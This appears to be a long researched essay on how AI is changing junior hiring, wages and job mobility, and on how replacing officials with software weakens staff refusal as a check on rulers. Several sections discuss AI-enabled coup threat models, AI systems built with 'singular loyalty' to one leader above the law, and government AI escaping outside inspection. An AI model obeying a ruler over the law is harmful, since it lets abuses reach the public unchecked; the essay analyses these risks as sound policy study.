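The most likely reason is that AI is better at what people learn from books than at what they learn on the job. Davis tests this in *AI is simultaneously aiding and replacing workers, wage data suggest* (Federal Reserve Bank of Dallas, February 2026), using the experience premium, the percentage by which experienced workers in an occupation earn more than beginners. The median premium is 40 per cent, but for lawyers and credit analysts it is more than 100 per cent. Greater exposure to AI was associated with slower wage growth in occupations with no experience premium and slightly faster growth in those with a high one, though the second result is less certain.

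Junior staff also seem to be easier to underpay, because their decisions to leave depend less on wages than those of mid-level or senior colleagues.

Senior staff of all ages have also become less likely to leave their employers, and in highly exposed occupations, whether they leave depends less on pay than it did before. A senior auditor whose salary has held up may still have fewer firms to go to after refusing to sign off on a company's accounts.

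### The missing young workers

In *Canaries in the Coal Mine*, Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026) study employment using records from ADP, a large American payroll company. Their main sample follows the same firms from January 2021 to June 2026 and covers 3.5 to 5 million workers a month. They divide occupations into fifths by exposure, mainly using the Eloundou scores, and track each age group separately.

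Between November 2022 and June 2026, the number of workers aged 22 to 25 fell by about 11 per cent in the two most exposed fifths of occupations and grew by about 10 per cent in the other three. Employment of young workers in the exposed occupations was therefore 19 per cent lower than if it had kept pace with the rest, compared with a shortfall of 15 per cent in July 2025. Experienced workers show no comparable gap.

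There are fewer young workers because firms did not hire them. Departures fell in both groups, and among the young they fell at least as much in the most exposed jobs as in the least exposed. The losses were concentrated in occupations where people mostly hand whole tasks to Claude, while employment held steady or grew where people mostly use it to help with their own work.

A 19 per cent shortfall among people aged 22 to 25 is consistent with Azar and colleagues' finding of no detectable change in total employment. That age group makes up less than a tenth of the ADP sample, so the shortfall would reduce the total by less than 2 per cent.

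The ADP sample overrepresents large firms and exposed occupations. Brynjolfsson and colleagues repeated the comparison with a national census survey for 2022 to 2024. The gap between the most and least exposed young workers was only about 2 percentage points, and could have been zero, compared with 13 points in the ADP records. In professional, information and financial services, the gaps in the two sources were close, both more than 20 points.

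The disagreement came from education, health and public administration, where the national survey showed young workers in the jobs most exposed to AI doing much better than those in the least exposed. Some of this difference may result from how the Census Bureau revised its population figures. Still, the result doesn't support the idea that governments have stopped recruiting the young officials AI could replace, and it is a reason not to apply findings about banks and law firms to the state.

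### The disagreement about pay

Brynjolfsson and colleagues conclude that employers have adjusted by hiring fewer people and have left base salaries largely unchanged. Azar and colleagues found that wages fell while employment stayed stable. Several differences between the studies could explain the conflicting results.

The payroll records cover only base salary, so they would not show cuts to bonuses or shares, which make up a large part of pay in many exposed jobs. This probably explains only some of the difference, though, because job advertisements usually leave out bonuses too.

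The two studies also make different comparisons. Brynjolfsson and colleagues compare average pay across all the firms in their sample, while Azar and colleagues compare occupations within the same firm. Suppose a software company raises its programmers' pay by 3 per cent and its caretakers' by 6, while a warehouse company raises everyone's by 1. The programmers' pay has fallen relative to the caretakers', but their rise may still be above the average across both firms. In the payroll data, people who stayed with the same employer did get slightly smaller rises in more exposed jobs, which is consistent with the wage study.

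The findings on new hires' pay are harder to reconcile. In the payroll records, young recruits' starting pay has no obvious relation to exposure, and older recruits in exposed jobs did slightly better than others. The fall in Revelio's starting wages might be an error, because Revelio estimates many of them from job titles, locations and similar details. But advertised wages, which need no such estimate, also fell. Alternatively, one of the two studies may have an unrepresentative sample of new hires.

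A change in who works in an occupation can also hide a pay cut. Suppose a firm has six senior lawyers on $150,000 and four juniors on $75,000, so its average salary is $120,000. If it leaves two junior posts empty, pays the other two juniors 10 per cent less and keeps the seniors' pay the same, the average rises to about $129,000.

Davis found that in the tenth of American industries most exposed to AI, employment had fallen by 1 per cent since late 2022, while average weekly pay had risen by 8.5 per cent, compared with 7.5 per cent nationally. In computer systems design, employment fell by 5 per cent and pay rose by 16.7 per cent. Across 205 occupations, exposure to AI had no relation to wage growth. Davis takes these results as a sign that AI replaces beginners and helps experienced staff. That is plausible, but the averages would look similar if firms had merely stopped hiring beginners.

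Edlich and Slok (2026), in *The Impact of AI on the U.S. Labor Market*, agree with the wage study. Using data on what people do with Claude to measure exposure, they found that real wages in highly exposed occupations grew 6.7 percentage points less than elsewhere after 2023, but they detected no effect on employment. Managers and professionals lost about 4 per cent, a barely statistically significant result, and the best-paid quarter of occupations showed no clear loss.

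This is the weakest of the wage studies. Edlich and Slok work for Apollo, an investment firm with a financial interest in what investors believe about AI and companies' wage costs. They also suggest that firms are keeping the gains from AI by paying lower wages, which wage data alone cannot show. Axios points out that only 11 occupations count as highly exposed, and that data-centre construction has been pushing up pay for electricians and builders in the comparison group. Programmers' pay could therefore fall relative to electricians' pay even if AI had not affected demand for programmers.

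The evidence for less hiring and less movement is therefore stronger than the evidence for lower pay. Wages in exposed junior jobs have probably fallen behind, but nobody can yet say with much confidence by how much.

### A million and a half jobs

A much-quoted estimate from November 2026 suggests a far larger loss. Researchers at the Burning Glass Institute, which studies the labour market, and the non-profit RAISE US estimated that the United States has 1.5 million fewer white-collar jobs than it would have had if growth had continued at its 2005–2019 rate. *1m+ missing jobs* (Irwin and Brown, 2026) reports that white-collar employment has fallen by about 700,000 since April 2023, while the rest of the economy has added 4.4 million jobs. The researchers found that most of the shortfall came from reduced hiring rather than layoffs.

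The fall of 700,000 is a count, but the 1.5 million figure depends on extending an old trend through the pandemic and beyond. The researchers caution that higher interest rates and the end of the pandemic hiring boom may account for part of the gap. RAISE US also has a stake in the subject. It has more than $500 million to spend on retraining and similar schemes, and its partners include Amazon, Microsoft, Anthropic and the OpenAI Foundation (Boak, 2026, *AI is plowing through the workplace*).

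Monthly figures from the same autumn were more encouraging. Professional and business services added about 70,000 of the 165,000 new American jobs in October (Marketplace, *Latest jobs report shows a white-collar hiring turnaround*, 2026). Vacancies also rose that month, by 162,000 in finance and insurance and by 108,000 in professional and business services (Irwin, *White-collar opportunities drive job openings*, 2026).

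But the rise in vacancies covers only one month. Across the economy, the hiring rate stayed at 3.4 per cent and the share of workers who quit slipped to 2.1 per cent. Workers with a good offer elsewhere are more likely to quit, so the rise in vacancies had not yet made the average worker's alternatives look better.

Lane (2026) argues in *AI and monetary policy*, a speech for the European Central Bank, that when a technology makes workers more productive, their share of the gain depends on their bargaining power and on institutions. If AI instead mainly makes capital more productive, the income goes to the owners of capital. This argument is theoretical, but it is consistent with Bivens and Zipperer's claim that technology alone does not determine wages.

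Lane also warns that AI could lead employers to shed more staff in a recession, because they would have a substitute ready. All the evidence since 2022 comes from years in which layoffs were rare. An employer that could already do without some of its professionals may not find out until it has a reason to cut jobs. If so, today's stable employment among experienced staff is weaker evidence of their security than it seems.

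### Interest rates, remote work and older trends

ChatGPT appeared at about the same time as other changes that affected office workers. The Federal Reserve, for example, began raising interest rates in March 2022. Zanna Iscenko and Fabien Curto Millet argued in *Looking for the Ladder* (2026) that the industries most exposed to AI may also have been especially sensitive to changes in interest rates.

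The evidence gives this explanation little support. When Brynjolfsson and colleagues adjusted for each occupation's sensitivity to interest rates, the shortfall of young workers in the most exposed fifth of occupations, compared with the least exposed, barely changed (17.8 percentage points instead of 17.9). The gap also kept widening after rates peaked. Their sensitivity measure dates from before 2020 and mainly reflects goods-producing industries, so it may miss some of the effect on office work. The wage study's within-firm comparison controls for interest rates better, because higher borrowing costs affect the whole firm.

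Remote work is a stronger alternative explanation for weak junior hiring. The jobs most exposed to AI are often ones people can do from home, and beginners may learn less and be less attractive to hire when their colleagues work elsewhere. Peter Lambert and Yannick Schindler found in *The Broken Ladder* (2026) that accounting for remote work considerably weakened the link between AI exposure and junior hiring.

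Brynjolfsson and colleagues applied the same method as closely as payroll records allowed and still found a link. They also found the gap in jobs that people mostly cannot do from home, such as bank teller and receptionist. Lambert and Schindler may have reached a different result because they used online profiles and job advertisements. But Azar and colleagues used similar data, and allowing for remote work did not remove the fall in wages. Remote work probably explains only part of the decline in junior hiring.

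Education makes a bigger difference than either. Once Brynjolfsson and colleagues allowed for the share of graduates in each occupation, the 18-point shortfall halved to about 9. Young graduates may have fared badly for reasons unrelated to AI, such as schooling disrupted by the pandemic. But if AI is best at the knowledge that universities teach, its effects should appear in jobs with many graduates, and adjusting for education removes part of what the economists want to measure. The true figure may lie anywhere between 9 and 18 points.

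Some of the decline began before ChatGPT was released, which is the most awkward evidence for the view that AI caused it. Morgan Frank and colleagues report this in *AI-exposed jobs deteriorated before ChatGPT* (2026). According to Allwork.Space's *New Survey Finds More Than Half Of Graduates Are Underemployed* (2025), the entry-level share of job advertisements fell from 43 to 28 per cent in software and from 41 to 26 per cent in consulting between 2018 and 2024, though ChatGPT was available for only the last two of those years.

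Payroll records show that employment of young workers in the most exposed occupations, relative to the least exposed, rose by about 13 percentage points up to mid-2020 and has since fallen by about 30. By November 2022, the fall had reversed the earlier rise, and the two groups were roughly back where they had been before the pandemic. A simple return to normal therefore doesn't explain the further fall of about 17 points since then.

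Azar and colleagues found no steady difference in wages between more and less exposed occupations before 2022, and the gap opened only afterwards. The wage evidence is therefore more useful than the hiring evidence for dating the change, but less useful for identifying who was affected.

AI has probably contributed to both changes, but how much is unclear. In *No Widespread Displacement, but the AI Employment Gap for Young Workers*, Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026) call their results descriptive. They add that the estimates that account for changes in each firm's overall hiring have become more sensitive to technical choices since they improved their data.

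### Where senior professionals will come from

A partner in an audit firm usually starts as a junior who checks invoices. The firm gets cheap work, and the junior learns what a suspicious account looks like. If software checks the invoices, the firm has less reason to pay for that training. Davis expects firms to find it uneconomic in the short run, but points out that they cannot go without it for ever, because today's experienced staff will retire.

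Training a junior is expensive, and a rival can hire that person as soon as the training is finished, so each employer has a reason to leave training to others. The cheap work juniors did used to cover much of the cost. As AI takes over that work, employers are more tempted to hire experienced staff whom other firms have trained.

A fall in junior hiring would take years to reduce the number of senior professionals. A hypothetical profession that takes in 1,000 people a year, all of whom become senior after ten years and then work for another 25, has 25,000 senior members. If its intake fell by 19 per cent in 2023 and stayed there, that number would not change until 2033, so for about a decade governments and professional bodies would see nothing wrong among senior members. The number would then drop by 190 a year, to 20,250 by 2058.

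A shortage of professionals could strengthen the position of those who remain. An auditor is harder to replace if a country has 20,000 auditors instead of 25,000, provided the law still requires an auditor's signature and AI cannot do the senior work too. Many licences also require years of supervised practice, so fewer junior posts may eventually mean fewer people who can lawfully sign. Companies that could not find anyone to sign would then have a good argument for relaxing the rule, as Utah's officials did when they cited the shortage of rural doctors.

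The juniors who remain may also learn less. Testimony to the Senate HELP Committee distinguishes two harms: AI can reduce the number of jobs that lead to better ones, and it can change what people learn in those jobs. The testimony concerns secretaries, bookkeepers and similar workers, but the second point applies at least as well to the professions. A lawyer who has only reviewed AI drafts may be less able to spot what a draft left out than one who spent years writing drafts, even if both hold the same licence.

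A firm that hires fewer beginners has fewer potential whistleblowers immediately, long before it runs short of senior staff.

### Refusal is missing from the data

None of these studies measures whether workers are willing or able to refuse an order. Pay is a poor proxy, because workers' power to refuse can rise while their wages fall. Mobility is a better guide to how much a worker risks by refusing, since a compliance officer with two job offers has less to lose than one with none. But workers who cannot leave might object more, because they have to live with the result.

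The closest evidence comes from Heese and Pérez-Cavazos, who found that American workers reported more safety violations after unemployment benefits rose. Fewer openings elsewhere should make them report less, so the decline in moves between jobs is the most worrying result so far, especially as it extends to senior staff. This is an inference, because the study covered safety reports and unemployment benefits, not job openings or other ways that workers put pressure on employers.

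The best study of pay and mobility, by Azar and colleagues, covers private offices, including law and accounting firms, but not public administration, hospitals or schools. It therefore leaves out prosecutors, tax officials, military officers and hospital doctors, who are among the people whose refusals matter most.

Economists could study refusal more directly by comparing how often compliance lawyers reject products, auditors qualify accounts or prosecutors decline cases in offices that have adopted AI and in similar offices that have not. They would need records that employers rarely publish, and the results would be hard to interpret. If a bank's lawyers rejected fewer products after the bank adopted AI, the bank might be proposing fewer unlawful ones, or the lawyers might have stopped objecting.

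## What changes when the staff is software

Wage and hiring figures cover people who still have jobs and could still refuse orders. Several writers have considered future governments and companies in which software does the work and an order can reach the public without passing through an employee. They all think that rulers and owners serve people partly because they need them, but they differ on how much AI it would take to end that need and whether anyone would have to intend it.

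### Rulers who need people

Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), by Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar, argues that even dictators rely on soldiers, officials and a wider workforce, each of which has some power because it could stop cooperating. AI could replace them with a workforce that has singular loyalty, meaning it obeys one person or a small group above law and rules. A leader has to win the allegiance of human staff and can lose it again, but developers could build it into an AI system. The leader's own supporters would also be at risk, because software could eventually replace them.

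Davidson and his co-authors expect pressure to make government and military AI systems follow the law, and they don't expect AI to be loyal to leaders by default. But they explain why that pressure might fail. Leaders with no plans to abuse their power still have everyday reasons to want obedient staff. It is also hard to specify what a system should do when laws, orders and ethical norms conflict, or when two authorities disagree about what is legal, and in an emergency few people may check the system.

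In one scenario, a company trains AI engineers to follow any legal instruction. Some human engineers want ethical limits as well, but managers reply that these would harm productivity. The software then does legal things that a person might have refused to do. Such software would have followed almost any government order in Germany after the Enabling Act of 1933, which let the government make laws without parliament.

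*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas et al., 2025) reaches a similar conclusion without assuming that anyone wants to seize power. Its title refers to people losing influence over the economy, culture and the state through many separate decisions to use AI in their place. People influence these systems openly, by voting or choosing what to buy, but also just by being needed, which is easy to overlook because they always have been. States expanded schooling and political rights partly because they needed educated workers and motivated soldiers. Companies make what ordinary people want largely because those people earn wages to spend.

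If AI did most of the work, states could live on taxes on AI profits, and companies could sell mainly to whoever received those profits. Elections would continue, but governments would lose less by ignoring the result. Kulveit and colleagues think competition would push even reluctant governments to automate, because a state that kept its human staff might fall behind its rivals. At first, automation might look like good government, with less petty corruption and faster services.

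Their best historical comparison is with "rentier states", which are funded largely by income such as oil revenue. A government that doesn't need to tax its citizens has less reason to give them a say, and it can use the money to keep the army and the elite loyal. Political scientists disagree about how strong this effect is. Michael Ross found in *The Oil Curse* (2012) that oil states were about 50 per cent more likely than others to be autocracies. Stephen Haber and Victor Menaldo followed countries over a much longer period in *Do Natural Resources Fuel Authoritarianism?* (2011) and found no general tendency for resource wealth to make them less democratic. Norway was a stable democracy before it found oil and has remained one.

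The comparison also covers only half of the argument, because oil can pay for a police force but can't do its work. The rulers of oil states still need people who will carry out their orders. Bahrain has recruited many of its police from Pakistan and other countries, and these officers have fewer ties to the people they might have to confront. Hiring them is closer to replacing staff with software, though foreign officers can still refuse, leave or talk to journalists. A state with both the money and the software would depend on its citizens less than any oil state does.

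### Staff with no reason to refuse

The legal scholars writing in Lawfare apply the argument to the US executive branch. Officials sometimes resist a president because they have their own moral and political commitments, because the law protects many of them when they refuse to break it, or because a later administration could prosecute them for obeying. None of these reasons applies to software. Unless the law requires otherwise, the scholars expect developers to optimise government AI for obedience to the president and senior appointees.

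In 2024 the Supreme Court gave presidents broad immunity from prosecution for their official acts, so the threat of prosecution now falls mainly on the people who carry out presidential orders. If software replaced those people, there would be fewer people left for the threat to deter.

AI could also help a government act before a court could stop it. Courts often restrain officials by ordering them to halt while a case is heard, which helps only if the harm takes time to occur. If software cancelled thousands of permits overnight, the people affected could only seek a remedy afterwards, which the scholars point out is especially hard to get from the federal government.

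Schneier and Sanders (2025), in *It's Time to Worry About DOGE's AI Plans*, worry more about how easily a leader could change what the staff does. They wrote while the Department of Government Efficiency (DOGE), Elon Musk's cost-cutting team, was reportedly planning to replace officials with AI. They compare the civil service to ballast that keeps government from changing direction quickly, and note that a president could swap one AI system for another much more easily than replace tens of thousands of officials. Laws always leave some room for judgement, and whoever wrote the AI's instructions would make the judgements that many officials make now.

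The same ease would help the next president undo the changes. Replaceable software raises the stakes of each election, as Schneier and Sanders note, but it doesn't by itself keep anyone in power.

Forethought and the Lawfare scholars seem to disagree about whether AI will be obedient by default, but they are probably describing different situations. Forethought assumes that the public and other parts of government will be watching when the army and the ministries adopt AI. The scholars describe what happens if no law sets limits. On both accounts, somebody outside the executive has to insist on those limits.

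### Four conditions

A ruler can use AI to do without the consent of staff only if four conditions hold. The AI must be good enough to do the work, and the government must use it in place of people. It must obey the leader rather than the law, the supplier or a middle-ranking official. It must also be hard for outsiders to inspect, because otherwise courts and legislators could see the abuse and respond.

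Versions of the argument differ in how capable AI must be. Forethought's version requires systems far beyond those of April 2025, able to outperform the best human experts and to control robots that replace soldiers. Today's models still fall well short of that, and no army can do without soldiers. The Lawfare scholars' version requires much less capable AI, and they think existing systems could already produce many of the risks they describe. A government could automate short decisions about benefits or permits long before it could automate the police.

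Governments use AI widely but have replaced few people with it. The United States government listed 3,611 uses of AI in 2025, up from 1,757 a year earlier (Global Government Forum, *Number of AI use cases in the US federal government*, 2026). Agencies had deployed or piloted about half of them. These figures don't show how many officials the software replaced, and many of the uses are chatbots or tools that summarise documents. But some systems work without step-by-step supervision. *‘Digital employees’ are coming to the Defense Logistics Agency* (Konkel, 2026) reports that nearly 200 AI agents were already running autonomously at that agency, which supplies the American armed forces.

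The Netherlands has announced perhaps the most ambitious cuts. It intends to remove 25,000 civil service posts, about 15 per cent of the total, and save €3.5 billion a year from 2035. The Straits Times' *Can AI replace government jobs?* (2026) reports that some ministries, inspectorates and agencies could lose up to 60 per cent of their staff, while the police and defence are exempt. Inspectorates are a check on companies and public bodies, so deep cuts there would matter more than the total suggests. The cabinet has decided how many posts to cut but will not present its AI plans until early 2027, according to The Straits Times' *Dutch government plans to cut 25,000 jobs in AI-led overhaul* (2026). Marieke Blom, chief economist at the bank ING, noted that the government hired more people after earlier cuts.

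The United Arab Emirates wants AI agents to transform half of its government's sectors, services and processes within two years. On 27 November 2026 it named 17 partners for the project. Gokulan reports in *UAE's next AI leap* that the government also plans to train 80,000 federal employees in AI, which suggests it expects to keep many of them. France, by contrast, has said it will not accept AI that replaces civil servants. An AI assistant it tested cut the time staff spent on writing tasks by about 12 per cent.

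AI is also giving officials more to do. The Straits Times describes a study that found 84 cases in 11 countries of people using AI to send governments large numbers of complaints, court claims and other requests. A government might respond by hiring more staff, or it might decide that only software can keep up.

People can disappear from decisions even when AI did not take their jobs. Rudolf Rojas, who manages IT security at the US Department of Agriculture, said in October 2026 that it was "untenable" to keep a person involved in AI tasks because staff and budget cuts had left too few people. Will (2026), in *Keeping a human in the AI loop is 'untenable' due to cuts*, also reports that Rojas would let agents work alone only with minimal access and strong security controls. An official from Customs and Border Protection at the same event wanted to keep people involved. If Rojas is right about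 the shortage, counts of jobs lost to AI will miss part of the problem, because cuts removed the department's reviewers first and left the software to work without them.

There is no public evidence that any government has AI systems that obey one leader above the law. Agencies mostly buy models that companies have trained under the companies' own rules, and many offices write the instructions. A central platform would make it easier to have AI systems obey one leader. The UAE's new system will let government bodies share AI tools, and the government wants at least 90 per cent of its AI agents and models to run on secure government infrastructure. That is a sensible way to protect data and save money, but in a country with hereditary rulers it could also let very few people control the instructions.

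Outsiders already find government AI hard to inspect. The White House Office of Management and Budget's *Guidance on 2025 Agency Artificial Intelligence Reporting* (2026) exempts the Department of Defense from the AI inventory deadline that applies to other agencies, and lets agencies report ordinary commercial AI products together instead of one by one. The Justice Department says it withheld some information from its list of 315 entries, according to FedAgent's *DOJ Expands AI Use for Law Enforcement*. Brookings' *Assessing the state of AI adoption across the federal government* warns that agencies report their uses inconsistently and that the inventories leave out AI deployed through DOGE. It also gives a different growth rate for 2025, 69 per cent instead of 105.

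Even a complete inventory would not reveal an abuse, because it lists systems and not the instructions officials give them. A tax agency could start using an approved audit tool against the president's enemies without changing the tool's entry in the inventory. Of the four conditions, poor visibility is the closest to being met, and it doesn't depend on further progress in AI.

### New people to depend on

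Software still depends on people to supply the model, run the data centre, write the instructions and repair the system when it fails, and any of them might refuse. Schmitz and Bryson (2025), in *A Moral Agency Framework for Legitimate Integration of AI in Bureaucracies*, warn that a supplier could use a government's dependence for "blackmail or ransom". They see this as a danger to the government, but a supplier could also use the same leverage to block an abuse.

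Anthropic tried to use it in this way when it sought assurances that the Pentagon would not use its Claude models for autonomous weapons or mass surveillance of Americans. The government refused to accept any restrictions, and the Pentagon designated the company a supply-chain risk. A federal appeals court upheld the designation by two votes to one in September 2026, according to *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026), by the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer. The majority accepted the government's argument that Anthropic's ability to influence its own models was a security risk. A California court had found a parallel designation unconstitutional in August, so the law is not settled.

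The company's refusal hurt both sides, but the Pentagon soon had an agreement with OpenAI, much as Nixon found someone else to dismiss Cox. Suppliers of the best models are scarcer than lawyers, so a government might struggle if they all refused. It could still use a model that anyone can download and run, since no supplier can withdraw it. Suppliers, whom voters cannot remove, may also refuse for poor reasons, such as a dispute over price.

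The engineers who maintain the systems have less protection than a large company has. There are few of them, a government can often replace them with contractors, and AI now does a growing share of software engineering. They may still be able to stop an order on the day it arrives, if nobody else knows how to change the system.

In *The Chancellor Trap*, Niu (2026) describes how Chinese emperors lost much of their real power to the people who sorted reports and drafted replies. The emperors had the right to make the final decision, but they could not read every report from a vast country. After the An Lushan rebellion in the eighth century, Tang emperors used palace eunuchs to carry military orders because the ordinary bureaucracy was too slow. The eunuchs eventually decided which reports the emperor saw first.

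AI systems that search files, rank documents and draft decisions now stand between leaders and the facts, much as officials do. A president who approves a hundred AI drafts a day depends on whoever chose what the system reads. Automation may therefore take power from officials without giving all of it to the ruler.

But this doesn't restore the check. In another of Niu's examples, Zhao Gao, the chancellor of the Qin dynasty, brought a deer to court and called it a horse. He later punished the officials who had said it was a deer, and after that nobody dared to contradict him. Zhao Gao limited the emperor's power, but this made nobody else safer. People who control a ruler's information may want to commit the same abuses as the ruler, or worse ones.

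Niu also found that, between 2016 and 2024, countries with more capable and more digital governments had fewer publicly recorded AI failures, after allowing for the size of their AI sectors. Niu suggests that these governments deal with failures internally, so the public never hears of them. They may instead have fewer failures, and the data cannot show which explanation is right.

Veitch (2025), in *Algorithmic A-Legality*, argues that AI will make authoritarian states less secure. These states control people through fear and loyalty to the nation or the party. Neither works on an AI agent, which no one can imprison and which can only imitate loyalty. But a ruler needs to frighten staff only because they might have aims of their own, and software that reliably does what it is told needs neither fear nor loyalty. Veitch's argument therefore depends on the further claim that autonomous AI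 will develop in ways its operators cannot control. Even if that happened, the public would not gain the control that the ruler lost.

Veitch's stronger point is that authoritarian governments often justify their rule by delivering economic growth, and growth that leaves many citizens without work because of AI could create a large and angry opposition. But those citizens would also have lost a means of putting pressure on the government, because a strike does much less when the state no longer needs the strikers' work. The strike that helped defeat Kapp in 1920 worked because the strikers ran Berlin's power and transport.

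### Friction, voters and moral agents

Schneier and Sanders accept that AI could help new leaders carry out the wishes of the people who elected them, and the Lawfare scholars see real benefits in a president who can put policies into effect. A government that won an election by promising higher pensions could start paying them within days. Much of the delay in keeping such promises today comes from old computer systems and backlogs that protect nobody.

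Schmitz and Bryson describe this as a trade-off between two purposes of a bureaucracy. One is to carry out the laws elected politicians make. The other is stewardship, which means keeping public institutions stable and able to serve people over the long term. Faster and more uniform administration helps the first but may harm the second, because a bureaucracy that can change quickly is less able to resist an extreme policy.

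Schmitz and Bryson argue that both purposes depend on officials being moral agents, people who can be held responsible for what they do. Officials accept limits on their discretion in return for secure careers. Governments can hold them to this bargain because officials care about losing a promotion, a job or their freedom. Software has no career to lose, so a person has to be responsible for what it does. If an agency doesn't decide who that person is, it creates what Schmitz and Bryson call an "ethics sink", in which responsibility disappears.

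Officials also have different moral outlooks. Drawing on the political theorist Bernardo Zacka, Schmitz and Bryson argue that these differences help officials to correct one another and make it possible for them to question orders and blow the whistle. One caseworker may be too strict, another may be too generous, and a third may ask why the rule exists. Replacing all three with the same model would make an agency's decisions more consistent, but if the model was wrong, it would be wrong in every case.

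This explains well why refusal is possible in an office full of people, but it is less convincing as evidence that refusal is likely. The German ministries of 1933 had plenty of moral agents, and most of them adapted. Schmitz and Bryson do not oppose government AI. They think ethics sinks result from design choices, and they ask agencies to keep clear lines of human accountability, let staff verify that the software works, and use AI only where it harms neither purpose. But verification takes people, and Rojas says his department doesn't have enough.

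### A benefits office at three levels of automation

Schneier and Sanders warn that if AI ran a welfare programme, a single change to the AI's instructions could make it favour one group over another. Who could prevent this depends on how much of the work is automated.

Suppose an office has 200 caseworkers, who each decide 500 disability claims a year. A minister orders it to reject every claim from a district that voted for the opposition. The district submits 5,000 claims a year, enough work for ten caseworkers, and a supervisor at any level can send its files to the most obliging ones. If software decides the claims, carrying out the order takes two people, one to write the new rule and one to approve it.

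| Claims decided by software alone | Caseworkers in the office | District's claims left to caseworkers | Caseworkers needed to reject those claims | People needed to change the software |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 200 | 5,000 | 10 | 0 |
| 50% | 100 | 2,500 | 5 | 2 |
| 95% | 10 | 250 | 1 | 2 |

Without automation, individual caseworkers can do little to stop the order by refusing it. Even if 60 of the 200 would never obey it, the minister needs only ten of the other 140. The supervisor could stop the order by declining to redirect the files, and the office's lawyers could object. But the greatest danger to the minister probably comes from the 190 caseworkers who are not involved. Some of them would notice that one district's files were going to the same few colleagues, and any of them could tell a journalist or a member of parliament.

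At 50 per cent, the software can reject half of the district's claims without any caseworker's help. If all the caseworkers refused, they would protect only the other half. They could still be useful witnesses, because they would handle claims from the same district and hear from people the software had rejected. They would have more power if the software drafted every decision and a caseworker had to sign it. The office could also manage with 100 caseworkers under this design, each signing 1,000 decisions a year. Every unlawful rejection would then need a caseworker's signature, although each caseworker would have only half as long to look at a claim.

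At 95 per cent automation, the two people who can change the software matter most. Each has more power to block an order by refusing than any caseworker had, because the minister could once choose ten willing people out of 200 but now needs both of them. If each had a 30 per cent chance of refusing, independently of the other, the order would fail about half the time. But the minister could then replace one or both much more easily than an office full of caseworkers. The ten remaining caseworkers would see only 250 of the district's 5,000 claims and might take months to notice a pattern.

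The number of willing people the minister needs falls from 11 to four, including the supervisor, while the number of caseworkers who might notice falls from 200 to ten. Automation therefore removes witnesses faster than it removes people who must agree. At 95 per cent automation, the best hope of stopping the minister lies mostly with people outside the office. The supplier might forbid such use, rejected claimants could appeal, and an auditor with access to the records could see that one district's rejection rate had jumped to nearly 100 per cent. Most of these people could act only after claimants had lost their money.

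Real benefits offices are probably nearer the top of the table, where software helps caseworkers rather than deciding claims. The US Department of Veterans Affairs lists 367 AI systems, some of which help to process benefits (Oliverio, 2026, *VA inventory report reveals 367 AI systems*).

Australia nevertheless ran a largely automated and unlawful benefits scheme with much simpler software. From 2015 its Robodebt programme took people's annual income from tax records, spread it evenly over the year, and demanded money back if the result didn't match what they had reported each fortnight. Lawyers in the social services department had advised in 2014 that this didn't fit the law. Staff had checked about 20,000 cases a year by hand, but the new system started about that many a week. Colleen Taylor, a compliance officer, complained to the head of her department in 2017, but the scheme continued.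 The government did not concede that the scheme was unlawful until November 2019, after Deanna Amato, a claimant, sued. By then it had demanded money it was not owed from more than 400,000 people.

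## What else could do the checking

The lawsuit that ended Robodebt came from outside the government's staff. Restraint might also come from the software itself. To replace professionals and managers as a check, a substitute must be able to withhold something an owner or ruler needs, disclose wrongdoing, or judge it with some authority. It also matters who can switch the substitute off. The table shows the situation as of December 2026.

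| Possible check | What it can do | Who can switch it off | Does it exist? |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI that refuses unlawful orders | Withhold | Its developer, or a customer who changes models | Partly |
| AI that reports wrongdoing | Disclose | Its developer, or a customer who changes models | Mainly in tests |
| Suppliers' terms of use | Withhold | The supplier, or a customer who buys elsewhere | Yes |
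| Assessors inside AI companies | Disclose, judge | The company | Since October 2026 |
| Laws requiring a human signature | Withhold | The legislature | In some fields |
| Courts and legislatures with their own AI | Judge | An executive that keeps back the records | Barely |
| Union contracts on AI | Withhold | Either side, when the contract ends | In a few occupations |
| AI that extends workers' expertise | Keep staff hard to replace | The employer | In a few products |
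| Cheap expertise for the public | Disclose, sue | Nobody easily | Yes |
| Displaced professionals | Organise | Nobody easily | Not as a movement |

### AI that refuses unlawful orders

*Law-Following AI* (O'Keefe, Ramakrishnan and colleagues, 2025) argues that the law should require AI agents in high-stakes work, above all in government, to refuse to break the law. Such agents would serve their employers loyally, but only within legal limits. The paper calls loyal agents without those limits "AI henchmen".

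O'Keefe and his co-authors give the example of a prison warden who forges a doctor's note to stop a disrespectful prisoner's medicine, causing the prisoner to lose their eyesight. In the United States, the prisoner can sue a human warden. If an AI warden did the same, the prisoner might have nobody to sue, because the software is not a legal person, the medical staff were deceived, and the state may be immune. O'Keefe and his co-authors would therefore keep AI agents out of certain government jobs unless developers could show that the agents reliably follow the law. They prefer this to banning all government AI, partly because a government may need AI to supervise other AI.

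Earlier proposals of this kind required programmers to translate statutes into code. Language models can read the statutes themselves, look up later cases and, in principle, consult a lawyer about hard ones.

An agent also has to recognise an improper order. *Artificial Intelligent Disobedience* (Mirsky, 2025) starts from guide dogs, which learn to ignore a command to walk into traffic. In Mirsky's five-step model, the agent keeps track of a standing goal, works out what the person wants now, infers how they plan to get it, checks that plan against the standing goal, and then objects, suggests an alternative or refuses.

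Suppose software at the tax agency had received John Dean's list in 1972. It would have had a standing goal of applying the tax laws without regard to party and an immediate request to audit some returns. It could have detected the conflict only by inferring that the people listed were all connected to George McGovern's campaign. If Dean had sent the names one at a time, mixed with ordinary cases, each request would have looked routine. The comparison with guide dogs is also limited, because a guide dog and its owner both want to cross the road safely, while a ruler who orders an abuse has good reason to hide the plan from the software.

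The law is an awkward standard for software in other ways. *Legal Alignment for Safe and Ethical AI* (2026) points out that many laws depend on a person's intent, and that some actions are harmless when people do them but harmful at the speed and scale of AI. *Superintelligence and Law* (2026) expresses doubt that developers can get AI to treat the law as a duty. A system whose goal is to make as much money as possible legally may become very good at finding loopholes. A ruler who controls the legislature can also change the law, as Hitler's government did in 1933.

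*Proceedings of the 2025 Workshop on Law-Following AI* (O'Keefe, Winter and colleagues, May 2026) still described law-following AI as a "plausibly desirable" technology. The nearest thing in use is the rules that developers publish for their own models. OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025) ranks instructions by authority, and its top-level "root" rules override anything a customer or user says. OpenAI commits in it never to let its models facilitate persecution or mass surveillance, but admits that they do not yet fully follow the document.

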